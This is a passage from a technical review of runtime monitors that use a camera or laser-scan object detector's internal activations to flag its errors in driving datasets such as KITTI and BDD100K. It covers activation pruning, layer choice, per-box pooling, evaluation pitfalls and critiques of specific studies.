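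Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed the method for a different purpose, recognising images unlike anything in a classifier's training data. They argued that the activations of large networks contain far more detail than the task needs. They tested three versions: leaving the surviving activations unchanged, replacing them all with one constant, and scaling them up. The constant is the sum of all activations before pruning divided by the number of survivors. The scaling factor is $e^{s_1/s_2}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sums before and after pruning. If the activations sum to 100 before pruning, and 20 survivors sum to 50, the constant is 5 and the scaling factor is about 7.4.

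For a ResNet-50 classifier, the average AUROC for separating familiar and unfamiliar images rose from 0.86 to 0.89 with pruning alone, and to 0.95 with pruning and scaling. One successor, *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), combines shaping with a measure of distance because shaping alone did poorly on images of textures.

In *Introspection of 2D Object Detection using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues adapted shaping to detectors and to errors on familiar kinds of image. They prune individual cells from the full feature maps, whereas Djurisic and colleagues, in their main ResNet-50 experiment, pruned after global average pooling and so removed whole channels. Djurisic and colleagues' original method also passes the shaped activations through the rest of the classifier. The detector version sends them only to the monitor, a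 small convolutional network, so the detections stay the same.

Perhaps for this reason, pruning alone worked better overall than pruning with scaling when Yatbaz and colleagues compared the two in their 2024 study. They point out that the original method computes a score directly from the classifier's output, which depends on the size of the activations, while their monitor learns its own features. The choice of percentile, *p*, is less settled. As they raised *p* from 70 to 90 on BDD100K, the missed-error rate moved between 11 and 35 percent without a clear trend. The value they chose, 75, did much better than the values tested on either side, so its advantage may be partly chance.

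Pruning can't add information, since the pruned block is computed from the full one. Any benefit must come from making the useful information easier for the monitor to learn from a limited number of frames.

### Early, middle and late layers

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* notes that the methods it covers mostly leave open which layer to monitor. For small objects, an early layer seems better because its cells are smaller. A distant pedestrian who measures 15 by 38 pixels covers about 4 by 10 cells in the first stage of the backbone, but only about half a cell by one in the last, where the response mixes with that of the surroundings. The choice is harder for partly occluded objects. An early layer responds to the edges of the visible half of a pedestrian behind a van, but a deeper layer with a wider view is more likely to respond to those edges as part of a person. For an object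 that the detector gives the wrong label, a late layer seems the natural choice because its channels distinguish kinds of object.

Keser and Knoll argue that early layers capture details essential for small and occluded objects, but the evidence only partly supports this. Their monitor takes the channel means of all four backbone stages and learns a weight for each. With Faster R-CNN, the second stage received half of the weight on KITTI and the third received 67 percent on BDD100K, but the first received almost none on either dataset. Keser and Knoll suggest that early features depend too much on the appearance of the image, which varies more in BDD100K.

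Their pooling may explain this more simply. The nearer pedestrian in the street photograph fills about 1 percent of the image and therefore about 1 percent of the cells at every stage, so the finer grid has no advantage after averaging over the whole map. The learned weights are also a weak measure of importance, because the AUROC on KITTI fell only from 0.84 to 0.82 when Keser and Knoll gave all four stages equal weight.

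Leaving layers out is a more direct test. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz and colleagues took three layers of their laser-scan detector and trained monitors on every combination of them, using four frames at a time. The AUROC was 0.661 with only the early block of the backbone, 0.694 with only the middle block and 0.637 with only the neck, the part that combines feature maps before the detection head. The early and middle blocks together gave the best result, 0.704, and adding the neck lowered it to 0.692. The neck's weakness looks real, but the smaller differences may not be, since the best monitor's AUROC differed by 0.032 between two sets of scenes.

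An earlier paper, *Run-Time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz et al., 2024), combined activations from several layers of laser-scan detectors. According to *TRIM*, it found that early layers worked better than the last one because fine grids suit sparse laser points. Photographs aren't sparse, so the advantage may not carry over to cameras. For camera images, Rahman and colleagues compared the channel means of the last layer with those of all convolutional layers in the backbone. Using all layers raised the AUROC in three of four combinations of dataset and backbone, but lowered it from 0.82 to 0.76 in the fourth.

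Individual frames also show the weaknesses of the last layer. In the 2024 study, a monitor that used only this layer raised no alarm when two detectors missed a distant person close to objects they had found, or when Faster R-CNN missed people in a dark part of a street. It did flag some misses of small objects that stood apart from others. Yatbaz and colleagues discuss only four scenes, so these examples don't establish how often the monitor fails or succeeds in such cases.

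Activations can also be recorded at the network's own pooling layers. In R-CNN, the last pooling layer outputs a block of 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 activations for each candidate region. Max pooling preserves a strong response to a tiny object, even if the response occupies a single cell. But if a channel responds strongly to a van and weakly to a pedestrian beside it, and both responses fall in the same window, the layer keeps only the response to the van. The layer also discards the position of the maximum within each window, which some visualisation methods save separately.

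A detector can do without much of this block. Shen and Xue (2014), in *Do More Drops in Pool5 Feature Maps for Better Object Detection*, set whole channels to zero if their activations varied a lot within a class or little between classes. A classifier trained on the edited features reached 59.8 mAP on a standard benchmark, compared with 58.5 for R-CNN and 58.8 when channels were zeroed at random. A channel that doesn't help classify objects could still help predict errors, for example if it responded to blur.

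### Features from one candidate box

Statistics of a whole feature map mix the detected object with everything else in the image, so researchers study a single detection by pooling only the part of the map inside its box. In *SAFE*, Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2022) recorded four backbone layers of Faster R-CNN and pooled them with RoIAlign, which interpolates between cells instead of rounding the box to whole cells. For each detected box, they reduced each layer to one number per channel and joined the four resulting lists. They aimed to recognise unfamiliar kinds of objects, but the same features can also be used to study ordinary detection errors.

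In *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026) kept more of the layout. For YOLOv8n, the smallest YOLOv8 model, they pooled a three-by-three grid from each of the three feature maps that enter the detection head. They also enlarged the box by half, pooled the ring around the original box, and included the difference between the box's centre and the ring. This difference could help identify a box that covers only part of an object, since the features just outside the box would resemble those inside.

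They then trained two models to predict the type of error in each box. One used the detector's outputs and the position and size of the box, and the other used the pooled features as well. They compared the two models in 16 conditions, which combined two datasets, two pairs of random seeds and four stages of training. The pooled features improved the ranking of duplicates, background errors and localisation errors in all 16 conditions, but they improved the ranking of classification errors in only two. This may be because the raw class scores, which both models used, already contained most of what the features could add about mislabelled objects. The conditions aren't independent, because each dataset had only 375 test images. The detectors had also seen only a small part of the usual training data, so a fully trained detector might give different results.

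Missed objects are the main difficulty for this approach because, as Nakaya and colleagues acknowledge, they have no predicted box in the final output and so no features to pool. Miller and colleagues found, however, that Faster R-CNN computes a well-placed box for most of the objects it misses and later discards it. A researcher with annotations can find that box and pool its features, but a monitor in a moving car would have no annotations and would have to find the box among all the candidates, most of which are on background.

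### What identical features rule out

Each kind of pooling makes some inputs indistinguishable, and so can the layers of the detector itself. Let *h*(*x*) be the activations of one layer for image *x*, and let *g* be any fixed calculation that uses only those activations, such as a statistic or a monitor. Then

$$h(x_1) = h(x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(h(x_1)) = g(h(x_2))$$

Suppose one photograph shows a pedestrian in deep shadow and another shows the same pavement empty. If the detector returns no box for either, it is wrong about the first and right about the second. But if the two photographs have identical features at the layer the monitor reads, the monitor must give both the same score. A larger monitor or more training data wouldn't help. Telling the two apart would require input from an earlier layer, another frame or another sensor. An earlier layer can help because each backbone stage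 is computed from the one before it, so a difference lost at one stage can't reappear later. The last stage may still be the better choice in practice if its remaining information is in a form the monitor can learn from more easily.

Exactly identical features are rare, but nearly identical ones cause much the same problem, because the remaining difference may be smaller than the ordinary variation between images. Wilson and colleagues discuss this as feature collapse. They state the desired property as a pair of bounds:

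$$L_1\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert \;\le\; L_2\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

The lower bound, with $L_1$ above zero, ensures that different images keep different features. The upper bound prevents a tiny change in the image from causing a huge change in the features. Wilson and colleagues chose layers with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, because earlier work had found that such connections tend to preserve differences. That finding doesn't guarantee that $L_1$ is above zero for their detectors, and they don't measure it.

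The limit applies separately to the layer's activations and to the statistics pooled from them. If one photograph activates a channel on the left and another activates it equally on the right, the layer's activations differ, but the channel's mean, maximum and standard deviation are the same. When a monitor built on pooled statistics fails, the layer may therefore still contain the information the monitor needed.

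### Information that the detector's head does not use

A monitor can also identify errors better than the detector's own output can, because the head may give the same result for different features. Suppose a head scores "person" by subtracting channel 2 from channel 1, and reports a person if the score exceeds 1. Activations of 5 and 4.5 give a score of 0.5, as do activations of 0.5 and 0, so the head reports nothing in either case. If, in the monitor's training data, the first pattern usually came from partly hidden pedestrians, the monitor could learn to raise an alarm when both channels are strongly active. It can learn this because it has its own weights and is trained on the detector's actual errors on new images.

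Rahman and colleagues observed that when a traffic-sign detector missed a sign, its feature maps usually still had regions of strong activation, and some of these matched the sign's location. They selected one feature map layer by trial, took the maximum across its channels, and drew a box around each strongly active region where the detector had reported nothing. For each region they recorded the maximum of every channel in 33 layers, which gave 4,640 numbers per region. A classifier then used these numbers to separate the missed signs from other active regions. At a setting that caught 80 percent of the missed signs, about 90 percent of its alarms were correct.

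The 80 percent refers only to missed signs that had produced an active region. Signs without one never reached the classifier and aren't counted as failures. The experiment shows that the head failed to use available information about some signs, but not how often a missed sign produces an active region.

### Time and memory

In the 2024 study, Yatbaz and colleagues measured the computing resources that four representations needed on an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics processor. One of them uses handcrafted features instead of activations. It combines image properties, such as the number of corners, with the detector's scores and boxes.

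| Representation | Preparation | Monitor on graphics processor | Peak graphics memory | Input size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, maximum and standard deviation | 8.3 ms | 0.04 ms | 12.5 MB | 0.03 MB |
| Cross-channel averages of several layers | not given | 0.20 ms | 8.7 MB | 0.34 MB |
| Pruned feature maps of the last layer | 74.7 ms | 2.98 ms | 77.9 MB | 7.9 MB |
| Handcrafted features | 203.5 ms | 0.02 ms | 0.003 MB | 0.004 MB |

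Preparing the inputs takes far longer than running the monitor wherever both times are known. With a camera that records ten frames per second, pruning would use three quarters of the 100 milliseconds available for each frame. Storage differs even more, since the inputs for 10,000 frames would take up 79 gigabytes as pruned maps and about 0.3 gigabytes as statistics.

Pruning could probably be much faster. *TRIM* computes five statistics, including two percentiles, for each of 640 channels in less than a millisecond on a newer graphics processor. Its best monitor, which uses 384 of those channels, then takes 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, not counting the hooks, the statistics or the data transfer. Keser and Knoll's monitor has 1.8 million parameters, compared with 11.2 million for the network that reads full feature maps. They state that all the methods they compare run in less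 than a millisecond, but Yatbaz and colleagues measured 3 milliseconds for pruned maps, even without counting the preparation.

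## Testing whether activations separate correct from incorrect detections

A monitor can work only if the activations differ between the cases a detector gets right and those it gets wrong. Researchers test this by training a monitor on known errors and measuring how well it recognises new ones. Nearly every published monitor does better than guessing on data similar to its training data. It is harder to show that this success comes from the detector's activations rather than from simpler facts, such as how many objects an image contains.

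### The procedure

In their 2024 study, Yatbaz and colleagues set out four steps that most of this work follows in some form:

1. Train the detector on 60 percent of the annotated images and freeze its weights.
2. Run it on the remaining images, record its activations, and compare its detections with the annotations to give every frame an error label.
3. Train the monitor on half of these frames, with the activations as input and the error label as the answer.
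4. Test the monitor on the other half, which neither model has seen.

KITTI has 7,481 annotated images, so the monitor learns from about 1,500 and the test uses about as many.

Neighbouring video frames look almost the same, so a monitor trained on one and tested on the next can do well by memorising the scene. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz and colleagues therefore kept each 20-second scene whole, using 560 scenes to train the monitor, 140 to choose its settings and 150 to test it. In their 2020 study of single frames, Rahman and colleagues took only one frame from each BDD100K video. However, they split KITTI's images at random, so views of the same street may have ended up in both the training and test sets.

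### Baselines, repeated runs and single objects

A detector already outputs confidence scores. If low scores flagged errors as well as an activation-based monitor does, there would be no reason to record activations, so a study needs a baseline that uses only the detector's output. There is reason to expect this baseline to perform worse, since a missed object may leave no box and therefore no score, but the study still has to run it.

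Reversing a score turns an AUROC of *a* into 1 − *a*, so a baseline far below 0.5 is informative but has the wrong sign. The confidence baseline in *TRIM* has an AUROC of 0.436, which would rise to 0.564 if high scores were taken to indicate errors, still well below the activation monitor's 0.704.

Monitors need to be trained more than once because their initial weights and the order of their training data are random. Yatbaz and colleagues trained the *TRIM* monitor with three random seeds. The AUROC had a standard deviation of only 0.003, so the gain from 0.686 with one frame to 0.704 with four appears real. The missed-error rate at a fixed cut-off was 34 percent, but its standard deviation was 10 percentage points. A study that trains each monitor once can therefore report a large difference in missed errors that would disappear if the training were repeated.

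Results for single objects are needed because a frame-level monitor may respond to rain, darkness or crowding in the whole scene rather than to a particular detection.

Few studies meet all three requirements:

| Study | Unit | Baseline from the detector's output | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, 2019, traffic signs | Image region | None; image classifiers instead | None reported |
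| Rahman and colleagues, 2020, single frames | Frame | Mean confidence; number of boxes | None reported |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2020, video | Ten frames | Confidence, size and overlap of boxes | None reported |
| Yatbaz and colleagues, 2024 | Frame | Only mixed with image properties | None reported |
| Keser and Knoll, 2026 | Frame | Unclear | None reported |
| Yatbaz and colleagues, *TRIM* | Frame | Highest confidence | Three seeds |
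| Nakaya and colleagues, 2026 | Detection | Class scores, position and size of the box | Two pairs of seeds |

### How many alarms are right

Neither the AUROC nor the missed-error rate gives the share of alarms that are correct, because that share also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a detector makes errors in 500 of 10,000 frames, and the monitor misses 10 percent of those frames and flags 30 percent of the rest. It catches 450 errors and raises 0.3 × 9,500 = 2,850 false alarms, so only 450 of its 3,300 alarms, or 14 percent, are correct. At ten frames per second, it would average more than three alarms per second over about 17 minutes.

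Let π be the share of frames that contain errors, *R* the share of errors the monitor catches, and *f* the share of good frames it flags. The precision of its alarms, the share that are right, is

$$P = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) f}$$

If 35 percent of the frames contained errors, 62 percent of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. With errors in 5 percent of frames, *f* would have to fall from 30 to 4.7 percent for half of the alarms to be correct.

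The test set in *TRIM* has 6,019 frames, of which 918 contain errors. When the monitor catches 90 percent of the errors, it also flags 64.2 percent of the error-free frames, producing roughly 830 correct alarms and 3,300 false ones. About 20 percent of its alarms are then correct, compared with 15 percent if it flagged frames at random. When it catches only half of the errors, 27 percent of its alarms are correct. Yatbaz and colleagues conclude that the monitor should supplement other evidence and not raise alarms alone.

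Whether a precision of 14 percent is acceptable depends on how harmful an error is. Rahman and colleagues used a scoring rule that gives a detector 1 point for a correct decision, subtracts half a point for a wrong one, and gives nothing if it abstains because of an alarm. Under this rule, abstaining raises the expected score only if more than two thirds of the alarms are right. For the alarms in the example, abstaining would help only if the penalty for an error were more than 6.3 times the reward for a correct decision. Missing a pedestrian surely deserves a larger penalty than that, but a car couldn't drive if it braked for three alarms per second.

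An engineer can limit the false-alarm rate in advance. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) explains how to do this for scores that recognise unfamiliar objects: ranking a new score against scores from held-out familiar data gives a p-value that bounds the false-alarm rate. The same method works for scores that detect errors. If 9 of 999 held-out good frames score at least as high as a new frame, the new frame's p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.01. Raising an alarm when the p-value is 0.05 or below will flag at most about 5 percent of good frames. This limit holds only while new frames resemble the held-out ones, and it doesn't guarantee that the monitor catches any errors.

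### The first activation monitors

In 2019, Rahman and colleagues built an alarm that looks for missed traffic signs in strongly active regions of the feature maps. Their detector missed 25 percent of the signs in Belgian test images at a confidence cut-off of 0.5. Lowering the cut-off would have recovered some of them, but the suitable value changed with the weather.

The alarm was compared with two image classifiers that examined boxes the detector had proposed and then rejected for low confidence. One flagged boxes that it could confidently assign to a type of sign, and the other labeled each box as a missed sign or background. At 80 percent recall, 29 and 49 percent of the classifiers' warnings were correct, compared with 90 percent of the alarm's.

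This comparison is weaker evidence for activations than it appears, because the methods didn't judge the same candidates. If missed signs made up half of the active regions but only a twentieth of the rejected boxes, the alarm would have had a much easier task. The comparison also lacks an obvious baseline, which is to rank the rejected boxes by the detector's own score. Unusually, the team trained the alarm on the same images as the detector, but that probably didn't inflate the result, since the test images were new to both models.

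The 2020 study of single frames has better baselines. Rahman and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 backbones and labelled frames with a low mAP as errors. They tried the detector's activations as inputs to the monitor, and also those of a separate network trained to classify ordinary photographs. They expected crowded frames to be hard, so they treated a large number of confident boxes as a sign of error. On KITTI this gave AUROCs of 0.13 and 0.11, which means that errors were concentrated in frames with few boxes. The table reports each simple score in the direction that gives the higher AUROC.

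| Input | KITTI, ResNet-18 | KITTI, ResNet-50 | BDD100K, ResNet-18 | BDD100K, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Number of boxes | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Separate image classifier, channel means | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Detector's last layer, channel means | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Detector's last layer, mean, maximum and standard deviation | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

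With ResNet-50 on KITTI, counting boxes works better than using the activations. Choosing the direction after seeing the test results gives the box count a slight advantage, but the effect is so strong that the training frames would almost certainly have shown it too. The mAP label probably explains much of the effect. In a frame with a single pedestrian, one miss reduces the average precision for people to zero, but in a crowd it lowers it only slightly. A detector that misses objects also outputs fewer boxes. The good results on KITTI are therefore weak evidence for an activation signature. On BDD100K, however, the activations clearly outperform both simple scores.

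The separate classifier is a stronger baseline. On KITTI, its channel means predict the detector's errors almost as well as the detector's own, and slightly better with ResNet-50. On BDD100K, the detector's own means score 0.04 to 0.06 higher in AUROC. Such a monitor apparently learns largely which images are hard, and many image networks could provide that information. The detector's activations seem to add some information specific to the detector, but it accounts for only a small part of the AUROC. At the team's chosen setting, the full monitor caught between 52 and 66 percent of the low-mAP frames when trained and tested on the same dataset.

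Rahman and colleagues also introduced a monitor in 2020 that assigns each ten-frame window to one of five mAP ranges. They counted a window with an mAP below 0.4 as an error. The monitor's AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.93 for Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, even though the test data always came from a dataset that neither model had trained on. A monitor that used channel means of the last layer reached 0.56 to 0.75, and one that used only the boxes reached 0.53 to 0.65.

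Some of these figures can't be right. The box baseline has the same twelve results for RetinaNet as for Faster R-CNN, with two rows swapped, which is very unlikely for two different detectors. In one RetinaNet setting, the activation monitor catches 95.3 percent of errors while flagging 5 percent of good windows, but in the same table, catching 95 percent requires flagging 10.9 percent. The monitor may still have a large lead over the last-layer baseline once such mistakes are corrected, but the size of its lead over box features is uncertain.

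### Pooled statistics against learned features

The 2024 study by Yatbaz and colleagues compared different ways of using activations under the same conditions. They trained Faster R-CNN and FCOS, a one-stage detector, with ResNet-50 backbones, and later added YOLOv8. The error labels use an mAP threshold of 0.5. One monitor was a small network that took pooled statistics of the last backbone layer as input. Another was a ResNet-18 that learned its own features from the same layer's full or pruned activation maps. Each table cell gives the AUROC and the missed-error rate.

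| Dataset and detector | Pooled statistics | Full maps | Pruned maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, FCOS | 0.84; 19.8% | 0.78; 24.4% | 0.81; 10.7% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.83; 35.0% | 0.76; 24.1% | 0.77; 16.8% |
| BDD100K, YOLOv8 | 0.77; 32.1% | 0.81; 23.2% | 0.82; 32.6% |
| KITTI, FCOS | 0.83; 31.6% | 0.81; 36.7% | 0.84; 49.0% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.84; 43.0% | 0.82; 37.4% | 0.83; 35.5% |
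| KITTI, YOLOv8 | 0.90; 20.7% | 0.86; 30.6% | 0.92; 8.3% |

Pooled statistics have a higher AUROC than full maps in five of the six cases, and than pruned maps in three. The full maps contain all the information in the statistics, so an ideal monitor would do at least as well with the maps. The larger network evidently failed to learn some of the useful patterns from the available frames. With YOLOv8, which has a different backbone, the pruned maps were best on both datasets. Yatbaz and colleagues chose the pruning settings on FCOS and didn't retune them for YOLOv8.

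The differences on KITTI are mostly too small to interpret. The published missed-error rates are all multiples of 1/98 for FCOS and 1/107 for Faster R-CNN, so the test sets must have contained about 100 error frames each. With so few errors, an AUROC of 0.84 has a standard error of about 0.025 from the choice of test frames alone, much larger than the 0.009 lead of pruned maps with FCOS. The comparison with other methods also uses the best of five percentile settings for pruned maps with FCOS, which gives pruning an advantage.

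Yatbaz and colleagues emphasise missed errors because they are dangerous, and pruning does well on missed-error rate on BDD100K with FCOS and Faster R-CNN. But a monitor can miss fewer errors by raising more alarms. One version of activation shaping missed only 1 percent of FCOS's errors on KITTI, yet its AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Without the false-alarm rate, we can't tell from the missed-error rates in the table which monitor is better.

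The study also tested the 2020 multi-layer monitor, adapted to single frames. Its AUROC of 0.69 to 0.76 was the lowest of the activation methods, which suggests that much of its earlier success came from the ten-frame window. The only baseline that used confidence scores was a set of handcrafted features, which reached 0.57 to 0.67. It scored 0.57 with Faster R-CNN on KITTI, even though the features included the number of boxes, which alone had reached 0.89 in the 2020 study. The two studies used different detectors and error thresholds, but the gap is large enough to suggest that this baseline was poorly fitted.

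### Layer Feature Attention

In June 2026, Keser and Knoll introduced Layer Feature Attention, a monitor that learns how much to rely on each layer of the backbone. It works in five steps:

1. Compute a list of channel means for each of the four ResNet-50 stages.
2. Multiply each list by its own learned matrix to bring all four to the same length, and rescale them.
3. Add a fifth list of learned numbers, the classification token, which starts out the same for every frame.
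4. Use one transformer block to mix information from the four layers into this token.
5. Pass the token to a small network that outputs "error" or "no error".

The weight of layer *ℓ* in the mixture is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{q \cdot k_\ell}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

where *q* is a list of numbers computed from the token, *k* with index *ℓ* is one computed from the layer, and *d* with index *h* is their length. A layer whose list points in a similar direction to *q* gets more weight.

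Keser and Knoll tested the monitor with their missed-object label on Faster R-CNN and on DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone. Each cell again gives the AUROC and the missed-error rate.

| Dataset and detector | "SF" baseline | Last layer | Last layer, pruned | Layer Feature Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.85; 18.1% | 0.89; 6.0% | 0.89; 6.0% | 0.91; 21.0% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.74; 31.3% | 0.79; 19.9% | 0.77; 45.6% | 0.84; 19.9% |
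| BDD100K, DETR | 0.80; 41.9% | 0.77; 33.3% | 0.77; 38.8% | 0.80; 13.2% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.70; 16.5% | 0.70; 4.2% | 0.70; 6.8% | 0.72; 3.1% |

Layer Feature Attention has the highest AUROC in all four cases, ranging from 0.72 to 0.91. Its lead over the best baseline is 0.05 for Faster R-CNN on KITTI, less than 0.01 for DETR on BDD100K, and about 0.02 in the other two cases. Keser and Knoll report no repeated runs, so the smallest lead could be due to chance.

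With DETR on KITTI, the new monitor misses 21 percent of the errors and the last-layer baseline only 6 percent. Keser and Knoll attribute this to DETR's accuracy, which they say left few error frames. Their own figures imply the opposite. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from which the precision follows:

$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1}$$

For the last-layer baseline, *R* is 0.94 and F1 is 0.95, so 96 percent of its alarms were right. AUROC can't be smaller than (1 − *f*)*R*, so an AUROC of 0.89 means that *f*, the share of good frames the baseline flagged, was at least 5 percent. By the precision formula, the baseline could flag that many good frames and still be right in 96 percent of its alarms only if at least about 60 percent of the frames were errors, assuming that F1 refers to error frames. When errors are that common, a monitor that raises alarms very often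 misses few errors and is still usually right. The baseline may simply have had a more sensitive cut-off, and Layer Feature Attention might have matched it with a lower one.

The ablations, in which Keser and Knoll removed parts of the method, raise the same problem. With Faster R-CNN on KITTI, the last layer alone gave an AUROC of 0.793, joining the four lists without attention gave 0.821 (equal weights gave about the same), and the full method gave 0.842. Using several layers thus accounts for slightly more than half of the improvement. Without attention, the missed-error rate rose from 20 to about 28 percent, so Keser and Knoll consider attention essential for reducing missed errors. However, F1 hardly changed. The F1 formula gives a precision of 62 percent with attention and 68 percent without it, so the full method caught more errors partly by raising more false alarms. The eight-point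 difference in the missed-error rate is also smaller than the standard deviation between runs in *TRIM*, although that paper tested a different monitor.

It isn't clear what the "SF" baseline is. Keser and Knoll expand it as "softmax features", meaning the detector's confidence scores, but they cite the single-frame study by Rahman and colleagues, whose main method pools activations. Yatbaz and colleagues cite the same study but use "SF" for "statistical features", meaning pooled activations. If the baseline is confidence scores, the activations add less than 0.01 to the AUROC for DETR on BDD100K, and confidence does better than the last layer with both detectors on that dataset. If it is pooled activations, Keser and Knoll have no confidence baseline.

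The description of the last-layer baselines is similarly ambiguous. Keser and Knoll first say that these baselines use channel means, and later that they use a ResNet-18 to process full feature maps. If they use channel means, the comparison shows the benefit of adding layers, but if they use a ResNet-18, one monitor is also six times the size of the other.

Keser and Knoll also conclude that the most informative layer depends on the dataset, because the learned layer weights peak at the second stage on KITTI and at the third on BDD100K. They show these weights only for Faster R-CNN and without repeated runs, so the weights might differ as much between two runs on the same dataset.

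### Comparing individual detections

Nakaya and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether activations separate correct from incorrect detections. They set aside 1,500 annotated images and used 750 to fit an error model, 375 to tune it and 375 to test it. All boxes from an image stayed in the same group. For each box, the model estimates the probabilities of a correct detection and of five types of false positive. To do this, it reduces the pooled features and detector outputs to at most 64 numbers and measures how well they match a bell-shaped distribution fitted to each outcome.

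*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* points out that a detector's confidence depends on the position and size of the box, so the baseline without activations still includes both. If it left them out, activations could appear useful merely because they indicate that a box is small.

To compare the models, Nakaya and colleagues used the area under the precision–recall curve, *A*, which a common type of error can raise by itself. They corrected it as

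$$A' = \frac{A-\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where π is the share of boxes with that type of error. Guessing then scores 0 and a perfect ranking 1. If 20 percent of boxes are background errors and *A* is 0.6, the corrected score is 0.5.

Averaged over the error types, the activations improved this score in 15 of 16 conditions. For boxes with both the wrong class and a poor position, they improved it in 12. Although the conditions share test images, these results are better evidence for an activation signature than any of the frame-level results, because the baseline already includes the obvious alternative explanations.

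The ranking of the boxes improved, but the probabilities mostly didn't. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, fell in only 4 of the 16 conditions. A box with a higher error score is more likely to be wrong, but a predicted error probability of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean that nine in ten such boxes are errors.

In the same study, Nakaya and colleagues ran a useful control on a different task, choosing new training images. They exchanged each box's activations with those of another box of the same predicted class and similar size, then used the altered error model to choose the images. If activations help because they carry information about the particular box, the exchange should remove the benefit. On COCO the detector did best with the original activations, but on BDD100K it did 0.1 points of mAP better with the exchanged ones.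 Choosing training images is a less direct task than recognising errors, so the BDD100K result doesn't contradict the better ranking. Applying the exchange to the ranking itself would be a stronger test.

Other object-level studies test this less directly. Wilson and colleagues trained their monitor with five random seeds, but it detects unfamiliar objects, not ordinary errors such as a badly placed box around a pedestrian. *FFAM* (2024) uses heat maps derived from activations to compare the correct and false detections of laser-scan detectors. The average maps for the two groups look similar, and *FFAM* concludes that false positives arise because the detector finds a pattern like that of a real object. False positives had only about a third as many laser points around them as correct detections, and included a smaller share of cars. Averaging over many detections can hide differences between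 individual ones, so a monitor might still be able to learn to tell correct detections from false ones.

None of these studies records activations from the detector's own pooling layers. Nakaya and colleagues and Wilson and colleagues pool features from other layers inside each box, so their results do not show whether an error is visible in the output of a max-pooling layer. They also do not report a comparison restricted to correct and incorrect detections in the same image. Such a comparison would hold the weather, the lighting and the number of objects constant, so a monitor could not separate them by identifying hard images.

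## Testing whether a signature holds for new data, detectors and tasks

A monitor that works on held-out KITTI frames has passed a fairly easy test, because those frames come from the same city as its training frames and the same detector processed them. A car in use drives to other places, and its manufacturer updates the detector. A claim that a monitor "generalises" can mean three different things:

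- *Data transfer*: the trained monitor still works when the same detector processes new kinds of images.
- *Detector transfer*: the trained monitor still works when it receives activations from a different detector.
- *Recipe transfer*: the method works again after researchers train a new monitor for the new data, detector or task.

Most published evidence concerns recipe transfer, in which the same method is used to train a new monitor for each dataset or detector. Keser and Knoll, for example, write that their results on BDD100K confirm that their method generalises beyond KITTI, but they trained a separate monitor for each dataset and detector and report no test of a KITTI monitor on BDD100K. Recipe transfer is enough for an engineer who can annotate a few thousand frames after every detector update. But a car that enters an unfamiliar city has no annotated frames from that city, so its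 monitor must work on the new data without retraining (data transfer).

### Why a monitor does not fit another detector

Detector transfer faces a basic obstacle, which is that the channels of a network have no fixed order. Let *x* be the input to a layer, *W* the layer's weights and *V* the weights of the next layer. If *P* puts the channels in a different order, then

$$V P^{\top}\max(0,\;P W x) \;=\; V\max(0,\;W x)$$

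The maximum applies to each channel separately, so if a layer's channels are reordered, the next layer can undo the reordering and the network's output stays the same. Training therefore favors no particular order, and which filter ends up in which channel depends on the random starting weights.

Suppose a monitor has learned that errors are common when the mean of channel 17 is high, because that channel responds to dark patches. A second detector, trained from different starting weights, might have a similar filter at channel 903, or two filters that each respond to some dark patches. Its channel 17 might respond to road markings, in which case the monitor would raise alarms at those instead. If the second detector has a different number of channels, the monitor can't accept its activations as input.

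To match channels between two detectors, an experimenter could run both on the same photographs and pair the channels whose activations rise and fall together. This requires no error labels, though some channels may have no partner. Matching is easier when the detectors start from the same pretrained backbone, because fine-tuning changes the weights gradually and each channel probably keeps roughly the same role in both. In their 2024 study of camera detectors, Yatbaz and colleagues gave both FCOS and Faster R-CNN a pretrained ResNet-50 backbone, so they could have tried one detector's monitor on the other, but they report no such test.

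A monitor can also work without the detector's channels. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) describes one for surgical video, where a segmentation network labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The monitor uses 22 measurements from outside the network, such as the shape of the labelled region, its change since previous frames, and the image's blur and brightness. Its designers chose these partly to avoid depending on one architecture's activations. The monitor can take input from any segmentation network, but it may need retraining because another network could fail on different images.

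### From KITTI to BDD100K and back

In the most direct test of transfer for camera detectors, Yatbaz and colleagues (2024) took monitors trained on one driving dataset and tested them on the other. They left out the handcrafted features because these had already performed poorly on a single dataset. Each cell gives the AUROC and the missed-error rate, with the training and test sets as published.

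| Detector, training set → test set | Pooled statistics | Cross-channel averages | Full maps | Pruned maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, BDD100K → KITTI | 0.61; 23.9% | 0.50; 0% | 0.36; 99.9% | 0.47; 0% |
| FCOS, KITTI → BDD100K | 0.58; 2.0% | 0.41; 0% | 0.38; 0% | 0.50; 0% |
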